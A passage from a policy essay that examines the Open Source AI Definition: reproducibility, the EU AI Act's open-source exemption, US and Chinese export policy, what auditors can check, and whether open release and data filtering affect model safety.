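Hatta thinks reproducibility should be much more central than OSI makes it. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), let people change and share a program on condition that they pass on the source code under the same terms. According to Hatta, this protected users because the running program comes from the source code by a known process. With AI, however, nobody can confirm that a model's weights came from the declared code and data. Hatta concludes that reproducible builds, which make this confirmation possible, should do for AI what copyleft did for software.

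Hatta's requirements include the exact training data, a deterministic training process, a record of software and hardware, and independent bodies that rebuild models and publish the results. Hatta accepts that full reproducibility is unaffordable for the largest models. He would start with small models and let auditors check samples.

Hatta's diagnosis is good, but the historical argument is weaker. The GPL dates from 1989, and by Hatta's own account the free-software community has worked on reproducible builds for only a little over a decade, so copyleft worked for about twenty years while hardly anyone could verify that a program matched its source. People could still read the source, change it and compile their own version, which supports OSI's view that reproducibility was never part of open source.

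Copyleft also applies to modified versions. Anyone who distributes a modified GPL program must release the modified source, whereas someone who fine-tunes Open-1B can keep the new data secret. Hatta wants AI systems to remain reproducible when they modify themselves, but admits that this is an open research problem. For ordinary fine-tuning, a licence would still have to require the release of the new data.

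OSI replies to all such proposals that people can add reproducibility on top of its definition. For an existing model, it can be too late to do this even when all the data is public, because the developer has to prepare for exact repetition before training starts. If the developer did not control the order of operations, outsiders cannot verify the model by retraining it, though they can train a new one reproducibly.

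If the data is withheld, the public can't verify the training, but private verification is still possible. The hospital could train its sepsis model the way Gensyn trained Open-1B, publish the hashes, and let an independent auditor replay training steps on the hospital's own computers. The patients' records would stay private, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor. That might satisfy a regulator but not Kühn, who wants the public to be able to reproduce the work.

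### How close is "substantially equivalent"?

The OSAID doesn't say how to test whether a rebuilt model meets its standard, but a recent project at Google shows one possible way. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) repeated the first two stages of training for Ai2's Olmo 3 7B with different software and on Google's own chips. Their model's performance matched the original's on held-out data (text kept out of training), though they did not try to reproduce the original bit for bit.

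At one point the new model seemed to be beating the original, but tests on held-out data showed that a bug in the data loading had let it memorise examples. The training curve alone would have made the faulty rebuild look like an improvement.

Google's project was an easier case than many that the OSAID has to cover. The team had the released data, started from Ai2's initial weights, and published the results jointly with Ai2. In another run, the team used its own random starting weights, and the training curve again followed the original closely, but that run covered only 3.5% of the first stage. Anyone trying to repeat the hospital's training would have to use data from different patients.

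A reasonable test of whether a rebuilt model matches the original would start from how much the model varies when its own developer retrains it. Michaelov and colleagues recommend studying several runs with different random seeds, and cite two projects that released such sets. One of them, PolyPythias, examined fifty runs of small Pythia models and found that training was generally very consistent across seeds, with a few outliers. Even an exact recipe therefore produces a range of models, and a rebuild could count as substantially equivalent if it fell within that range.

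If the hospital retrained its sepsis model ten times and the detection rate varied from 83% to 89%, the second hospital's 84% would be unremarkable. If all ten runs fell between 87% and 89%, the 84% would reflect a real difference. The hospitals should compare the models' errors as well as their averages. They should also test both models on the same patients, since otherwise a lower score might only mean that one hospital has harder cases.

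Hatta proposes something similar for cases where exact repetition is impractical. Developers would state in advance how much numerical difference they allow and which statistical test they will use. OSI could ask for the same without requiring anyone to release private data. A hospital can afford to train a small model ten times, but training a large language model costs so much that hardly anyone will repeat it that often. Its developers would have to estimate the range of results from smaller versions and hope that it holds at full size.

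## What the dispute means for rules on open-weight models

Calling a model open source can bring a developer legal benefits as well as a good reputation. The European Union's AI Act exempts the providers of some open-source models from certain duties. Under a loose definition of open source, a company can claim this exemption by publishing its weights, but a stricter definition might require it to publish its training code and data too.

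OSI argued for a single recognised definition in March 2024, before it had finished the OSAID. *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024), its letter to a US government agency, credited the success of open-source software to having one definition and one list of approved licences, around which developers, companies and governments could cooperate. The letter cited an estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion, but the estimate doesn't measure how much the definition contributed to that value. The argument is still sensible, because a legislature that gives open source special treatment needs a test that a company clearly passes or fails.

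OSI is less careful about what its definition guarantees. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), it writes that open weights let people run a model on their own hardware and fine-tune it, but not fully study or modify it. As an example of what open-source AI adds, it describes an experiment in which researchers put new information into the training data of Ai2's Olmo and watched the model memorise and forget it. OSI says this was possible only because Olmo is open-source AI. But the researchers used Olmo's full dataset and its checkpoints, and a developer can satisfy the OSAID without releasing either.

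On an undated page about open weights, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) credits open-source AI with "complete reproducibility", which is hard to reconcile with its 2024 argument that reproducibility is a separate goal. A lawmaker who relied on that page would expect too much from the "open source" label.

### What counts as open source in the EU

The exemption is part of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under them, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations) and it can generate language, images or video. The hospital's sepsis model would fall outside these rules because it does only one task, though other parts of the Act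 might cover it.

The duties come mainly from the European Commission's *Article 53*, and openness lifts about half of them:

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Lifted | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
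| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Does not apply | Applies |

To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and share the model. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences set such a limit at 700 million monthly users.

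The provider also may not charge for the model. The Commission counts it as charging if businesses must pay while academics do not, or if people can use the model only on a website that shows paid advertisements. The provider may still sell optional support or a premium version.

The Commission's guidelines are inconsistent about restrictions on use. One paragraph says a licence should impose none, apart from terms about attribution and redistribution. Another lets licensors forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate. The OSAID requires freedom to use a system for any purpose, so a licence that forbade work on weapons might satisfy the Commission but not OSI.

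A bigger difference is that Article 53 does not make the exemption depend on releasing training code or data. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, concludes that the Act's definition does not guarantee access to the training data or a practical way to replicate the model. The paper lists code among what a provider must release, but Article 53 requires only the weights and the information about architecture and use.

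The exemption exists because publishing these things already makes a model transparent. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source providers need not keep documentation of the training process, the data, the computing resources and the energy used. Nobody can learn most of this from the weights. The provider of an open-weight model may therefore keep fewer training records than a closed competitor must. It still has to cooperate with the Commission, but it cannot provide records it did not keep.

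*Recital 104*, an explanatory passage of the Act, acknowledges that an open release may reveal little about the training data or about compliance with copyright law. The Act therefore still requires the copyright policy and the public summary. But the summary is much less detailed than the OSAID's data information. For text collected from the web, providers using the European Commission's template name the top 10% of domains by amount of content, which is not enough to rebuild the dataset.

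This mismatch seems to be the best legal argument for something like the OSAID. If the exemption required developers to publish the data information and training code specified in the OSAID, the public would get most of the information that regulators now give up.

### How systemic risk ends the exemption

Under the Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, the Act presumes a model has such capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation. A provider whose model crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model does not have systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the provider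 must meet every duty in the table, whatever the model's licence.

People who modify a model rarely take on these duties. Under the guidelines, they become providers only if their changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Even then, they need to document only their changes, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the modified model is also treated as having systemic risk.

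The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but left the exemption unchanged. The amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July, changes Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

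### One model under three rules

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows how far the definitions differ. Anyone can download its weights under the MIT licence, which allows any use, and DeepSeek has described the architecture in detail. But DeepSeek has not released the complete training code or listed the sources of its training data.

R1 appears to fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek built R1 on a model with 37 billion active parameters, which it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The later training that produced R1 added comparatively little computation.

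| Requirement | EU exemption | OSAID | Full-data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights under a permissive licence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Complete training code | Not required | Fail | Fail |
| Detailed description of all training data | Not required | Fail | Fail |
| The training data itself | Not required | Not required | Fail |
| Result for R1 | Qualifies, unless the Commission designates it | Not open source | Not open source |

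DeepSeek could pass the OSAID without publishing any of its training data, by releasing the code and a thorough description of the data. If EU law used the OSAID as its test, DeepSeek would have a realistic way to keep the exemption. A full-data rule, meaning the OSAID plus a duty to publish the training data, would leave it almost no realistic way to do so, because copyright law would probably prevent it from republishing much of what it trained on.

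DeepSeek might still prefer losing the exemption to describing its training data in detail, which could help competitors and invite copyright claims. The exemption mostly spares developers paperwork. A stricter definition would make the label more informative, but companies would not necessarily disclose more.

### Open releases in US and Chinese policy

US policy has mostly distinguished models by whether people can download their weights. In 2024, OSI wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had asked for comments on models with "widely available model weights". The agency's report that July recommended monitoring the risks of such models but not restricting them for the time being. A US export rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025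 that it would rescind the rule. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) encouraged "open-source and open-weight" models and described both as models that anyone can download and modify. None of these policies treated models differently based on their training data.

OSI has backed the same broad category. *We Must Open the Frontier* (15 September 2026) supports calls for the United States to develop more open models, because they increase competition, lower costs and give users local control. OSI issued the statement jointly with the Open Forum for AI, a university-led group for which it leads on policy. The statement sets out the benefits of both open-source AI and open-weight models. On 16 September, OSI published its post arguing that open source is better than open weights.

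These positions are consistent, since OSI thinks either kind of release is better than a closed model. But if governments support both kinds equally, developers gain little from the extra work the OSAID requires.

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. The public consultation closed on 15 November.

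Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026) reports in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* that the draft would restrict a model that meets any one of several conditions. These include training with at least 10^26 operations, having at least two trillion parameters, and ranking among the world's ten most capable models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. Rong expects it to escape the controls anyway, because DeepSeek has published the full weights under the MIT licence. Rong calls this full open-sourcing and does not mention the training data.

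Neither Rong nor AsiaOne reports a definition of "open source" in the draft. If officials read the term as Rong does, R1 would count too. The missing definition matters most for new models, because the exemption covers technology that is already public, and a model is not public until its first release. Beijing seems to want some control over that release. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. Its source was a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster.

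### What an auditor can check

Suppose a regulator suspects that a model gives worse medical advice in Polish than in English. An auditor with only the weights can ask the same questions in both languages thousands of times and measure the gap. The auditor can also examine the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the model on more Polish text to see whether the gap closes. This is enough for many regulatory purposes, because the law often regulates what a product does rather than how it came to behave that way.

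The auditor cannot tell from the weights why the gap exists. With data information and training code, the auditor might find that a filter had discarded most Polish medical pages as low quality. The auditor could run the same filter on a fresh sample of Polish websites to see whether it has that effect, but would still have to trust the developer's account of the data.

With the full data, the auditor can count the Polish medical pages, read some of them, and determine whether the data contains a particular novel or a patient's records. Without the data, an auditor can sometimes show that a model was trained on a text by getting it to reproduce long passages, but failure to reproduce them proves little. Even with full access, the auditor cannot confirm that the developer handed over everything unless the training is exactly repeatable, as Gensyn made it for Open-1B.

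A regulator can inspect training data in confidence, so the need for audits is a weaker reason than open science for requiring providers to publish all of it. The need for audits better supports requiring every provider to keep good records, including those the EU now exempts.

### Does open release make models more dangerous?

The company behind an online chatbot can block a dangerous request or shut the service down. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, and anyone who has them can remove much of a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. The OSAID sets no safety conditions. In its 2024 letter, the Open Source Initiative admitted an "ongoing tension" between openness and safety, but also argued that open systems improve safety because more people can study their risks.

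EU law makes some allowance for this loss of control. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated this October, the law has since 2 December 2026 banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, if the provider intended this or failed to take reasonable precautions against it. When someone gets around the precautions, the provider must take corrective measures. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that what counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. This is fair to providers, who cannot repair copies they do not control, but it makes the precautions they take before release more important.

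Removing hazardous material from the training data is one such precaution. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out biology text that could help someone make weapons. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen. Filtering did not harm the models' unrelated abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

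Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Filtering out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

These results suggest that publishing the training data adds little danger once a developer has released an unfiltered model. The model has already learned from the hazardous text, and most of that text probably came from the public web. A collection of laboratory protocols that the developer compiled itself would be an exception. The training code mainly helps people who can afford to train their own large model.

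A filtered model's training data should be fairly safe to publish, because the worst documents have been removed, and publishing it would let outsiders check that the filter worked. Publishing the filter is riskier, because a program that finds hazardous documents in order to delete them can also be used to collect them. The results of O'Brien and colleagues imply that someone could then feed those documents to the model in prompts. The OSAID requires developers to release their filtering code and makes no exception for hazardous material. The extra risk is probably small compared with the risk from the weights of a highly capable unfiltered model, but OSI could reduce it by letting developers describe such a filter without publishing it.

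OSI's general reply, in its FAQ, is that responsible development and government regulation of AI are "a separate conversation". This is reasonable for a definition, since the Open Source Definition does not require software to be safe either. The AI Act also separates the two questions: one clause defines which models count as open, and another imposes safety duties on the most capable models whether or not they are open. The separation works only if lawmakers do not treat the label as evidence of safety, because a model can meet every requirement of the OSAID and still be dangerous.
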